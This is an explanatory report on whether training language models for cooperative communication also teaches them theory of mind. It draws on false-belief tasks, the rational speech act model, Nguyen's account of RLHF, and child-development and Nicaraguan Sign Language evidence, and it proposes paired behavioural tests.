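# Does training language models to communicate cooperatively also teach them to model other minds?

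## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting it. Companies usually train a model further before releasing it as an assistant, so that it follows instructions and gives replies people find useful. Researchers have also tested these models for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) suggested that the further training improves performance on these tests because it rewards cooperative communication, which depends on taking the other party's perspective.

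Van Duijn and colleagues, following the philosopher Paul Grice and others, argue that human communication relies on an ability and a willingness to coordinate with another mind. Children are constantly rewarded for this as they grow up, and people who do not manage it risk social exclusion. The paper sees a similar pressure in instruction tuning, its name for the further training. Human feedback favours replies that cooperate with the user, which "may amount to an enhanced capacity for coordinating with an interaction partner's perspective". On this argument, theory-of-mind tests draw on the same capacity, so instruction tuning should raise scores on them too.

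They offered this as an interpretation of a gap they had already found between models with and without instruction tuning, and did not claim that the better models have theory of mind as humans do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, pointed out that the comparison included only one matched pair, Falcon and Falcon-Instruct, so differences in size or design could explain the rest of the gap. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, later tested the idea on more models and called the answer "nuanced". It remains open whether skill in communicating and in modelling other minds grow together in trained models, and what would make them do so.

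### Two abilities that are easy to confuse

Communicative competence is success in using language with a partner. It covers being understood, understanding what the partner means, and repairing misunderstandings. Part of it is pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, or choosing words based on how a listener will interpret them.

This report uses "mental-state modelling" and "theory of mind" interchangeably to mean inferring what another agent believes, knows, wants or intends, and using that to explain or predict what the agent does. The interlocutor is the agent, whether a person or a system, that a model is exchanging messages with.

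A model can often communicate cooperatively without modelling other minds. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant which platform the Leiden train leaves from, and the assistant replies that it leaves from platform 5 and that there is a café next to the stairs. The reply is fluent, correct and useful to nearly anyone who might ask, and producing it takes a timetable and some familiarity with how people answer such questions. Now suppose the traveller mentioned earlier that she has until 10:40, but the train leaves at 10:14. Given the same reply, she goes to the café and misses the train. To recognise that it should mention the departure time, the assistant needs to estimate what she believes.

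*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare question-answering system built on a language model generates a likely continuation of the text, with no grasp of what the person asking wants to know or how the answer will change their beliefs. The argument concerns only this simple system, so it leaves open whether more training could teach a model to estimate these things.

What it means to "have" theory of mind is also ambiguous. Hu and colleagues separate two standards. Under the first, a model has the ability if it gives the answers people give. Under the second, it must also reach those answers by the kind of computation people use. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table gives the same products as someone who knows how to multiply, but only for the pairs of numbers it contains. Most published scores measure whether answers match. The 2023 proposal is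 about a capacity, which is a stronger claim, so a higher score supports it only to the extent that the test rules out the equivalent of a lookup table.

### A false-belief story and its control

The most common test is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced for children in 1983. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recount that none of the children aged three to four in that sample passed, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

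In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote new stories of this type for a language model. In one, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in. Sean goes to the kitchen, and while he is out Anna moves the book to the basket. He comes back and wants to read more. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Sean goes to get the book from the". The right word is "box", because Sean doesn't know that Anna moved the book.

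The true-belief control keeps the same people, objects and places, but Sean watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen, so the right word is "basket".

A model can pass either the false-belief stories or the controls alone by following a fixed rule. Always naming the place where the character first left the object gets every false-belief story right and every control wrong, and always naming the object's real location does the reverse. To get both right, a model has to change its answer according to what the character saw.

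A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Trott and colleagues could compute log p(box) − log p(basket) instead of relying on the model's stated answer. The value is positive when "box" is more probable and negative when "basket" is. If the model is sensitive to what Sean knows, the value should be higher in the false-belief story than in the control.

They also varied the last sentence. "Sean goes to get the book from the" is an implicit cue because it mentions only an action. "Sean thinks the book is in the" is an explicit cue because it mentions the belief. People tend to say "thinks" when they doubt that the thought is true and "knows" otherwise, so "thinks" alone can push a model towards the false-belief answer, whatever happens in the story.

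### Characters and interlocutors

Sean is a character the model reads about in a story. The story supplies every fact that bears on his belief, and nothing the model outputs will change what he thinks. The traveller at the station is an interlocutor. The model has to infer her beliefs from her messages, without being told what she has or hasn't seen, and each reply it gives may change them.

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) draws the same contrast for evaluation. Existing benchmarks mostly present a story, a question and a set of options, and researchers score the answers for accuracy. In interactive evaluation, researchers instead study a whole dialogue, whose course depends on the model, the human and the task. They measure outcomes such as whether the human reached the goal or how satisfied the human was.

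There is some evidence that language models can be better at modelling a third person's beliefs than the user's. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether 15 models would confirm that someone holds a false belief. The models did so in 80.7% of cases when the believer was a third person and in 54.4% when it was the user. The later journal version covered 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* reports that they still had trouble with statements beginning "I believe that". These are not current models. The result could also arise because a model with a strong habit of correcting users answers about the fact when asked about the belief. Such a model would fail to respond properly to the user's belief, but it may still have registered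 it.

The distinction matters for the 2023 proposal because the training it appeals to concerns an interlocutor, the user whose request the model must satisfy, while the tests it tries to explain performance on are mostly about characters. For the proposal to hold, practice in coordinating with a user has to carry over to stories about people like Sean. Finding out whether communication training teaches models to model their partners will also require tests about partners.

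### What each stage of training rewards

"Instruction tuning" covers several procedures, and they do not exert the same pressure. In the usual order they run as follows.

1. Text prediction, also called pre-training. The model receives part of a passage and assigns probabilities to what comes next, and training raises the probability of the continuation that the passage actually contains. The result is a base model. What pays here is matching the text, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. Trott and colleagues note that this regime includes no social interaction and no notion of communicative intent. It does include a great many stories and conversations, though, and the next word in some of them depends on what a person believes.

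2. Supervised fine-tuning. The model goes on predicting text, but the text now consists of requests paired with good replies. Training rewards resemblance to those replies. Nobody reacts to what the model itself produces.

3. Preference optimisation. A judge, often a human rater, compares two replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that works straight from the comparisons. What pays is a reply that the judge likes, and the judge need not be the person who needed the answer.

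4. Reinforcement learning. The model produces its own replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback the score usually comes from a second model fitted to human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it comes from an automatic check, for instance whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. A check of that sort involves no listener.

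5. Multi-agent training. Experimenters update models on the results of their exchanges with other trained agents. One model might describe an object and another pick it out from a set, with a reward for both when the pick is right. Here the reward depends on being understood.

Post-training is all the training that follows text prediction, and developers combine its steps differently. Kouwenhoven and colleagues list Llama 3 instruct models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, K2-V2 with supervised fine-tuning only, and OLMo 2 and 3 with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. The comparison with human cooperation fits preference training fairly well, because someone judges whether the reply serves the request, but it fits supervised fine-tuning less well. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call the analogy less clear for training aimed at step-by-step reasoning. We can therefore infer little about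 cooperation from a finding that "post-training" helped or hurt on a false-belief task until we know which steps the model went through.

### Four explanations and what they predict

If models that communicate better also score better on tests of mental-state modelling, at least four explanations would fit that pattern. They differ in what effect an intervention should have.

On the account closest to the 2023 proposal, communication training builds mental-state modelling. If so, the same model should do better on belief tests after such training than before it. The gain should appear on true-belief controls as well as false-belief stories, and it should persist when the tests are reworded. Rewarding the model for communicating successfully with a partner who has different information should also help more than an equal amount of training on mathematics.

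Cooperative training could lower scores on written tests. Hu and colleagues discuss a story about a bag of popcorn that is labelled "chocolate" but is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. A cooperative speaker would have a reason for mentioning the label, so a model trained to be cooperative may give it too much weight and answer that the character expects chocolate. In that case, a lower score after training would reflect more pragmatic reasoning, even though it led to the wrong answer.

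The dependence could also run the other way, with mental-state modelling improving communication. An assistant that can estimate what its listener knows can leave that out and explain the rest. If so, training a model only to infer beliefs should improve its conversations. Disabling the internal units that carry information about beliefs should make communication worse, especially when the two parties know different things. Hu and colleagues describe a result that would count against a strict version of this view, namely models with good pragmatic abilities that fail at theory of mind. Psychologists still disagree over whether humans can have one ability without the other.

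Scale and general ability may explain both abilities. Larger models improve at many tasks at once, and these two could be among them. If so, the link between communication and belief scores across models should shrink or vanish once researchers account for size and performance on unrelated tasks. Training one ability should also improve the other no more than it improves an unrelated skill such as arithmetic. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) give this account some support in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. Across 41 models, they tested whether parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model), amount of training text or instruction tuning predicted false-belief accuracy. Only parameter count did so reliably, and a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points in accuracy. They did not measure communication, so the finding supports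 only the part of the account that concerns belief reasoning.

Finally, post-training may only bring out what the base model already had. Van Duijn and colleagues come close to this view. They cite evidence that models learn most of their capacities in pre-training, describe base models as "essentially 'complete'", and say that instruction tuning teaches a model to apply its knowledge appropriately. But a few lines later they write of an enhanced capacity, which is a different claim. If post-training only brings the ability out, a suitable prompt should close much of the gap between a base model and its tuned version, and so should reading the base model's probabilities instead of its answers. A small amount of tuning on almost any kind of instruction should be enough. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, should already find the character's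 belief in the base model.

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version controls for size, but it can't show whether training built an ability or brought out one the model already had, because either would raise the score. To tell these apart, researchers would need a belief problem that the base model fails under every prompt and every way of reading its output, but that the same model solves after learning to communicate. Both explanations could also be true. A large base model might have a rough ability to track beliefs, preference training might make it usable, and practice with partners might then extend it.

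## Why cooperative communication might require a model of the listener

Practice with partners can teach a model to track their beliefs only if its success depends on doing so. Grice gave the best-known reason to think that successful communication between people depends on tracking beliefs. He saw talking as a kind of purposeful, rational action. A speaker chooses her words so that the hearer will recognise what she wants to convey, and the hearer assumes that she is cooperating and infers her intention from her words. Each therefore needs some idea of what the other has in mind.

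Woensdregt, Cummins and Smith (2020), in *A computational model of the cultural co-evolution of language and mindreading*, give two everyday examples. A speaker has to model her audience to decide between "the house" and "a house", because "the house" only works if the hearer can tell which one she means. A hearer who takes "I'm tired" to mean "Let's go home" has inferred a wish that the words do not express.

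The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues ran experiments, reviewed by Woensdregt and colleagues, in which children aged one and a half to two worked out which object a new word named even though the word and the object never occurred together. The children could not follow the speaker's gaze to the object, so they had to rely on what she seemed to be trying to do. Malle's *The Relation Between Language and Theory of Mind in Development and Evolution* cites evidence that joint attention, in which a child registers that she and an adult are attending to the same thing, is critical in early word learning. On this view, children can read intentions to some degree before they acquire most of their language.

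But a toddler who guesses what an adult is looking for needs a simpler understanding of other minds than a four-year-old who knows that Sean wrongly thinks the book is still in the box. Woensdregt and colleagues note that researchers still dispute the minimum amount of mindreading that communication requires. Grice makes a strong case that communication involves recognising intentions, but a weaker case that it involves representing false beliefs.

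### Grice's argument as a calculation

Grice also proposed maxims that hearers expect speakers to follow, such as being truthful, relevant, informative and clear. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, observe that the maxims are hard to formalise and predict only the direction of an effect, while people's judgements are graded. They favour the rational speech act (RSA) model, which replaces the maxims with a speaker who tries to be useful to a listener and a listener who knows this.

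The model has three layers. In the formulas below, s is the thing the speaker wants to pick out, u is what she says, and ∝ means "is proportional to", with the values rescaled to add up to 1.

- The literal listener takes the word at face value: L₀(s | u) ∝ [u is true of s] × P(s). The bracket is 1 if the word fits the object and 0 if it does not, and P(s) is how likely the object was to come up in the first place.
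- The speaker prefers words that would lead a literal listener to the right object: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(s | u) − C(u))). C(u) is the effort of saying the word. The number α, her rationality, sets how strongly she favours the better word.
- The pragmatic listener reasons about that speaker: L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s).

A standard teaching example, from *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework*, has a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". If all three objects are equally likely, words take no effort to say and α is 1, the speaker uses each word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener who heard it would pick the object she means.

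Now she says "blue". Two objects are blue, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.5. The pragmatic listener works out how likely she was to say "blue" for each object. If she meant the blue square, "blue" and "square" would each give a literal listener a 0.5 chance of picking it, so she would say "blue" half the time. If she meant the blue circle, "circle" would raise that chance to 1 while "blue" would leave it at 0.5. She chooses words in proportion to these chances, so she would say "blue" a third of the time. The pragmatic listener scales 1/2 and 1/3 to sum to 1, which gives probabilities of 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle.

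The shift is small because this speaker is only loosely rational. The square's probability rises to about 0.71 with α at 2 and about 0.94 with α at 5. Prior expectations also matter. If the pragmatic listener expects the circle to be twice as likely a topic as either square, but the imagined literal listener does not, the circle's probability given "blue" is about 0.57 at the original α. The best interpretation of "blue" in the same scene changes because the listener's beliefs about the speaker have changed.

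Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which participants divided 100 dollars between possible answers, betting on what a speaker would say or what a listener would understand. The bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. Most people did not reason much deeper, though. In several experiments, participants did no better than chance when a puzzle required extra layers of "she thinks that I think", and in a more complex experiment about 15% showed signs of deeper reasoning.

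A close fit means only that the answers match, whether they come from people or language models. Hu and colleagues still think such fits are worth looking for in language models, because they could provide a different kind of evidence from scores on false-belief stories and a possible explanation of how a model arrives at its pragmatic behaviour.

The basic RSA speaker in the example reasons about the same literal listener whoever she is talking to. She needs to know what words mean and which objects are on the table, but nothing about this particular listener. A trained system could therefore behave like this speaker and still treat all its users alike. Goodman and Frank describe extensions that add uncertainty about the other person, in which the listener infers the speaker's topic, or even what she takes a word to mean, along with the message.

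### Preference training as speaking to an imagined listener

*Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers* (Nguyen, 2023) connects this family of models to how companies train assistants. It treats a request as a communication game. The language model has an intention z*, such as giving a concise and faithful summary, and a context c, such as the article. It wins if the listener infers exactly that intention from its output u.

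An ideal speaker would run every possible sentence past a perfect copy of the listener. Real speakers lack the time and the copy, so Nguyen gives his "bounded pragmatic speaker" two parts. A base speaker proposes sentences that are likely to be relevant, and a "theory-of-mind listener", an approximate model of the real one, estimates how well each would convey the intention. The two multiply:

S_bps(u | z*, c) ∝ S_base(u | z*, c) × L_ToM(z* | u, c)

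Nguyen shows that any language model fits this description. Using the model's own probabilities for both parts amounts to squaring them, which does not change which output is most probable. He calls this version trivial but values it because it splits one opaque system into two parts that researchers can examine and improve separately. The fit is not evidence that a base model represents a listener.

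His result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has more content. In a popular version of RLHF, developers fit a reward function R to human ratings and then adjust the model S_θ to maximise

E[R(u)] − β × KL(S_θ ‖ S₀)

The first term is the average reward of the model's outputs. The second is a penalty for drifting from the pre-trained model S₀, and β sets its size. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

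Dividing the training objective by β and reversing its sign turns the goal into minimising KL(S_θ ‖ S₀) − E[R(u)/β]. Nguyen then interprets the pre-trained model as the base speaker and the reward as a listener, setting L_ToM proportional to exp(R(u)/β). The expression then becomes KL(S_θ ‖ S_bps), apart from a constant, so training pushes the model towards the output distribution of a bounded pragmatic speaker. Statisticians call this method variational inference. It fits a distribution that is easy to sample from as closely as possible to one that is hard to compute.

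To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that a pre-trained model gives a technical reply 70% of the time and a plain one 30% of the time, and that the reward function scores the plain reply one point higher. If β is 1, the plain reply's weight is multiplied by e, about 2.72, and the ideal trained model gives it 54% of the time. If β is 0.5, the weight is multiplied by e², about 7.39, and the model gives it 76% of the time.

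*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) summarises Nguyen as proposing that RLHF gives models abilities like theory of mind for anticipating how a listener will interpret them. The mathematics alone is not enough to support this claim, because the same three steps work for any reward function. One could put the scores from an automatic checker of arithmetic answers through exp(R/β) and call the result a listener, even though no listener is involved. Whether RLHF involves a model of a listener depends on what the reward measures.

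Nguyen acknowledges that this listener is limited. He describes a full listener model as a table with a row for every intention and a column for every utterance. A reward function has only the row for the intended meaning. It can score a summary at 6 out of 10, but it can't show whether the reader found the summary too long or unfaithful. The function also predicts only a person's immediate judgement, not what she will later believe or do. He adds that models may learn to reason about such things in other ways, such as by imitating written records of human thought.

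Another limit is that the equivalence describes the target distribution of training, which a network could approach in different ways. Nguyen compares RLHF to turning slow deliberation into fast habit: the reward function and the pre-trained model supply the slow reasoning, and the tuned model learns outputs that agree with it. The reasoning stored in the tuned model may generalise well, or it may amount to a large set of good habits, and either could bring the network close to the target distribution.

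A language model could communicate better because its goals have changed, even if it represents its listener the same way as before. Goodman and Frank note that a speaker who values kindness as well as information will speak politely. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* applies this type of speaker model to language models giving feedback in socially sensitive situations. The speaker model assigns weights to informing the listener, sparing their feelings and presenting oneself well, and the paper compares these weights across base models, feedback datasets and training methods. If preference training mainly changes these weights, users may well like the replies better even though the language model estimates their beliefs no more accurately than before.

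Nguyen describes a method, which he credits to Zhao and colleagues, for identifying a speaker model's weakness. The model generates candidate outputs and a person ranks them. If the person's top choice does much better on the task than the model's own choice, the model can generate a good sentence but misjudged how the listener would interpret it. If even the person's top choice does poorly, the weakness is in generating candidates.

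### When it pays to tell listeners apart

This leaves open whether training rewards a model for noticing who it is talking to. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows when it does. Suppose an assistant helps people whose bicycle gears slip. It can tell them to turn the barrel adjuster, or to turn the small knob where the cable enters the mechanism at the back wheel. The technical term works for every expert (1.0) but only one novice in five (0.2). The plain description works for four in five people in each group (0.8).

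An assistant that can tell experts from novices uses the technical term with experts and a plain description with novices, while one with a fixed habit uses the same wording with everyone. Their average success depends on the mix of listeners.

| Share of experts | Always the term | Always the description | Adapting to the listener | Gain over the best habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
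| 90% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The gain peaks at 75% experts, where the two habits work equally well and neither works very well. It disappears when everyone is an expert or everyone is a novice. Training with uniform partners rewards a fixed habit, however much the training depends on being understood. This applies to a model that practises only with copies of itself, if the copies all know the same things. It also applies to a model whose raters have similar backgrounds, though what user feedback rewards in practice is an empirical question.

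Modeling the listener helps only if listeners vary and the assistant can tell which kind it is addressing. Suppose three quarters of listeners are experts, and the wording of each request provides a hint that is right with probability q for experts and novices alike. An assistant that follows the hint succeeds with probability 0.65 + 0.30q. Its success rate is 0.95 if the hint is always right, 0.89 if it is right 80% of the time, and 0.80 if it is right half the time, which is no better than treating every listener the same way.

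When the mix is more lopsided, the hint has to be more accurate to be worth following. With 90% experts and a hint that is right with probability q, following the hint succeeds with probability 0.74 + 0.24q, while always using the term succeeds 92% of the time. Following the hint is therefore better only if it is right more than 75% of the time. A model that ignores a 70% reliable hint about its user may have learned what its training rewarded.

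An assistant with poor hints about the listener's expertise can also ask. If the answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when 75% of listeners are experts, as long as the penalty for the extra exchange is less than 0.15 on the same scale. To teach an assistant to ask, training has to reward results beyond the immediate reply, because the question alone doesn't help anyone fix their gears. This is one practical consequence of Nguyen's complaint that reward functions capture only immediate judgements.

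Woensdregt and colleagues built a simulation in which language itself provides the clues to a partner's perspective. Each learner observes what a speaker says in various situations and has to infer both what her words mean and how she sees the world. Her speech reveals a lot about her perspective if her words are precise, but nothing if every word could refer to anything. Over simulated generations, precise vocabularies evolved under pressure to communicate successfully, and also under pressure to infer perspectives accurately.

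Later generations became better at inferring each other's perspectives because they shared a more informative language. Their built-in capacity to learn about perspectives had not changed. Similarly, in multi-agent training, two models that develop clearer ways of communicating could score higher at inferring each other's perspectives without either becoming better at this with unfamiliar partners.

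Even a model that adapts to its listener need not represent what the listener believes. In the bicycle case, if experts always used jargon and novices never did, a model could get the full benefit of adapting by answering jargon with jargon. This rule depends only on a feature of the message. Such rules become less practical as listeners vary in more ways. If ten separate facts matter and a listener may or may not know each of them, a separate rule for each combination would require 1,024 rules, while a list of what the listener knows needs only ten entries. Training on partners with varied gaps in their knowledge therefore favours something closer to a belief model, but doesn't guarantee that a network will learn one. Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by building an explicit listener model into the agent.

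### What the human evidence adds

In people, language ability and theory of mind are clearly linked. Hu et al. and Woensdregt et al. both cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Milligan et al. as evidence of this link in childhood. Nilsson and Jensen de López pooled 17 studies of 745 children aged 4 to 12, according to Aalborg University's *Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind* (2016). Children with specific language impairment scored 0.98 standard deviations lower on theory-of-mind tests than typically developing children of the same age, a large difference.

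Other factors could produce such a link. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between false-belief understanding and executive function, the skills people use to control attention and impulses. A child who can hold back her first answer may do better on both language tests and belief tests. Woensdregt and colleagues also describe a large twin study in which verbal ability and mindreading correlated strongly, and the same features of the children's environment predicted both. In language models, scale and general ability could likewise explain both skills.

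Training studies deal with this more directly. Many of them concern sentential complements, which are sentences embedded in another sentence, like "it's her book" in "She thinks it's her book". The embedded sentence can be false while the whole is true, so the construction is a natural way to express a false belief. In *The Influence of Language on Theory of Mind*, Hale and Tager-Flusberg (2003) randomly assigned sixty preschoolers who had failed tests of both false belief and complements to different kinds of training. Children who practised either complements or false-belief tasks improved on false-belief tests, but those who practised relative clauses, which also put one clause inside another, did not.

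The result is weaker evidence for a causal role of language than it looks. Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues, in *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, point out that children in the complement group heard only two genuine complement clauses. Most of the sentences they heard quoted someone directly, as in "The boy says, 'I kissed Grover.'" The false-belief tests also used complements in their questions, so children might have got better at understanding the questions without getting better at reasoning about belief.

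Lohmann and Tomasello (2003), in *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, tried to separate the effects of grammar and conversation. Over three sessions, some three-year-olds talked with an adult about objects that look like one thing but are really another. The conversation switched between the two views without using words for mental states. Other children heard complement sentences without the deceptive objects. Both groups improved at understanding false beliefs. Children who saw the objects with hardly any language did not, and combining perspective-shifting talk with complements worked best. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues also find problems with this study, because the children in the talk-only group apparently heard "Let's hear what he says", a complement construction, 16 times, and the tests again contained complements.

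Boeg Thomsen and colleagues then ran a study designed to remove these faults. They assigned 76 English three-year-olds to three groups, which did the same activities about contrasting mental states over eight sessions in four weeks. The adults used simple clauses with one group, first-person complements such as "I thought that the book was in the drawer" with another, and third-person complements with the last. No false-belief test contained a complement, and the analysis controlled for memory, executive function and general language. The first-person group progressed significantly more than the simple-clause group. The third-person group did not, but the two complement groups did not differ significantly. This is better evidence that language helps with belief itself, but it comes from one modest sample. An earlier study, with only two sessions of watching videos, found no effect on children's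 spoken answers.

A natural experiment in Nicaragua covers a much longer period of experience. Deaf children there created a new sign language, and later cohorts developed it further. Woensdregt and colleagues report that Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave signers a false-belief task that required very little language. The first cohort did worse than the second, despite being about ten years older on average. Two years later, members of the first cohort had started using mental-state verbs that the second cohort had added to the language, and their understanding of false belief had improved.

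Other deaf adults in Nicaragua grew up without a signing community and communicate with their families through their own gestures, known as homesign. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, found that these homesigners could work out what another person sees and could pass a test about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. But Woensdregt and colleagues report that both hearing people and the first cohort of signers did better than the homesigners on tests of false belief.

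These comparisons do not wholly support the 2023 proposal. Homesigners and first-cohort signers had communicated with other people all their lives, presumably with every incentive to make themselves understood, yet they did not reach the level of the second cohort. The change for the first cohort was that they acquired verbs for thinking and knowing, and children in the training studies gained from talk that contrasted different views of a situation. People may learn less about other minds from making themselves understood than from hearing others discuss what people think. Text prediction exposes a language model to an enormous amount of such discussion before anyone rewards it for cooperating.

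Researchers disagree about which part of language helps children reason about false beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* sets out three accounts: complements may mark a stage of general language growth, they may come with conversation about minds, or they may give children a format for reasoning about several views at once. Language models allow a more drastic test than is possible with children. Hu and colleagues relay a suggestion to train models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then compare their performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

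Tomasello's word-learning experiments suggest that the influence also runs from mindreading to language. Malle thinks the balance shifts with age: infants use early social understanding to learn language, and older children use language to refine their understanding of minds. Language models reverse much of this order, since they become fluent before they have a partner to talk to.

### How far habits can go

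Grice's argument may overstate how much people think about each other when they talk. Malle imagines Franzy, a chimpanzee who shows his caretaker a red card whenever he wants to play ball. Franzy might understand that the caretaker knows what the card means, or he might only have learned that a game tends to follow when he shows it. The card coordinates them equally well either way, and Malle thinks we should seriously consider calling it communication even if Franzy has only learned the association.

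Human conversation offers more realistic examples. Goodman and Frank acknowledge extensive evidence that speakers are often egocentric and prone to error, and that they follow personal habits of wording. Malle reports that some autistic children catch up in language in later years but still find it hard to infer what others think, and that they compensate with elaborate if-then rules for dealing with people. Hu and colleagues cite Bosco and colleagues (2018) and Babarczy and colleagues (2024) for the view that pragmatics and theory of mind are distinct abilities that don't always occur together.

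Even the traveller who missed her train to Leiden would have caught it if the assistant always gave the departure time along with the platform. It could do this out of habit, without estimating anything about her, and text prediction or preference training could instil that habit.

Defenders of the Gricean view can accept most of this. Nguyen's account of slow reasoning becoming fast response suggests that someone who now acts out of habit may have worked the matter out earlier. Redundant speech is also ambiguous evidence. In a game where "glasses" would be enough to pick out a face, speakers often say "glasses and no hat". Goodman and Frank suggest that this may be a reasonable precaution by a speaker who is unsure whether her partner will draw the intended inference. If so, what looks like habit reflects a judgement about the listener.

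Their better reply is that habits succeed where listeners are alike and fail where they differ. A standard answer about trains won't help a traveller who wrongly believes her ticket is valid on the express, unless it lists every mistake a traveller might make. In the bicycle example, the plain description never does badly, but it misses a tenth of the possible successes when half the listeners are experts and half are novices. Most conversations probably contain few such cases, so a model with little more than good habits can look like a good communicator on average. To detect anything beyond habits, researchers need pairs of cases in which the request is the same but the listeners know different things and so need different replies.

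## Behavioural tests that separate the two abilities

If communicative competence and mental-state modelling are separate abilities in language models, it should be possible to find each without the other. A model might get its message across without tracking anything about its partner, or it might correctly report what the partner believes but then act as if it didn't know.

A model that converses well but fails a belief test is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because the belief test may have been harder. Difficulty is a less plausible explanation if other models pass the belief test but converse poorly. The choice of belief test also matters. Trott and colleagues report that a person's score on one theory of mind test often doesn't predict their score on another, or how they behave around other people. So a model that communicates well and fails one belief test might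 have passed a different one.

Hu and colleagues describe early signs of communication without a model of the partner's mind. In 2023, Barattieri di San Pietro and colleagues found that language models' pragmatic skills were mostly human-like, except those that require representing someone's mental state. Another 2023 study found that models struggled most with humour and irony. Both studies tested models that are now old, and both looked for mismatches between the two abilities in only one direction.

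### Changing only what the partner has seen

A researcher can expose a habit with pairs of cases that use the same request and dialogue wording and differ only in what the partner has seen.

Suppose the traveller is again on her way to the Leiden train. The railway has sent two alerts to her phone: the train now leaves from platform 8, and only the front four carriages go to Leiden. She writes to the assistant, "I'm walking to the Leiden train. What should I know?" Her watch can display only one short line, so the assistant must choose one fact. Without that limit, an assistant could avoid every error by always mentioning both.

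The assistant also receives a record of what has reached her, and only this record differs between versions. The last three columns show what each of three strategies would produce.

| Version | Record | Habit: always give the platform | Surface cue: give the unopened alert | Partner model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | She opened the platform alert. The carriage alert is unopened. | Platform (wrong) | Carriages (right) | Carriages (right) |
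| B | She opened the carriage alert. The platform alert is unopened. | Platform (right) | Platform (right) | Platform (right) |
| C | Her brother had her phone and opened the platform alert. The carriage alert is unopened, but a conductor told her about the carriages. | Platform (right) | Carriages (wrong) | Platform (right) |
| D | Her brother had her phone and opened the carriage alert. The platform alert is unopened, but a conductor told her about the platform. | Platform (wrong) | Platform (wrong) | Carriages (right) |

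The habit and the surface cue each get two of the four versions right, the same as a coin toss would on average. The researcher can tell them apart by scoring the versions in pairs, A with B and C with D, and counting a pair only if both replies are right. The habit passes neither pair, the surface cue passes one, and the partner model passes both. A coin toss passes a quarter of pairs on average.

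A model could still pass by using a second rule, such as "if her brother opened an alert, give that one". Researchers can make such rules implausible by varying the scenario. Trott and colleagues take this advice from Halina, who wrote about the same problem in animal research. An ape that responds in the same way to closed eyes, an opaque barrier and a turned head is treating them all as ways of not seeing. For the traveller, the researcher could add an announcement she missed because she was wearing headphones, and an alert in a language she doesn't read. It also helps to include versions that change what another passenger has seen, which shouldn't affect the reply.

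The researcher can then ask the model whether the traveller knows about the platform, using a fresh conversation because the question could prompt the model to consider what she knows. If the model answers correctly but sends her the wrong fact, it had the information and did not use it. If it sends the right fact but answers wrongly, it may be following a rule that does not involve her beliefs, or it may track her beliefs in a way that it can't put into words.

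### A battery of 192 stories

The stories about Sean and Anna apply the same method to a character. Trott and colleagues wrote 12 stories, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differ in whether the belief is true or false, whether the cue is explicit or implicit, which location (original or new) is mentioned first, and which is mentioned last.

Besides the true-belief control, which catches fixed rules, each feature of the design removes an easier explanation of a good score:

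- The stories were new, so GPT-3, the model they tested, could not have memorised them.
- GPT-3 leaned towards the object's real location after "goes to get the book from the" and towards the original location after "thinks the book is in the". With explicit cues alone, it would have seemed better at false beliefs than it was.
- GPT-3 also favoured the original location when the passage mentioned it first. In the most natural way of telling the story the original location does come first, which would have raised the false-belief score. Which location came up last made no significant difference.
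- Each passage names both locations twice, so a model can't succeed by choosing the word it has seen more often.

GPT-3 preferred the right location in 74.5% of passages, and people gave the right one 82.7% of the time. The human figure leaves out 513 of 1,156 online participants, whom Trott and colleagues excluded for wrongly answering questions about where the object really was. With them included, accuracy was 55.8%. The researchers had fixed the exclusion rules in advance, and three quarters of the wrong answers to those questions named neither location, which suggests that the excluded participants weren't paying attention.

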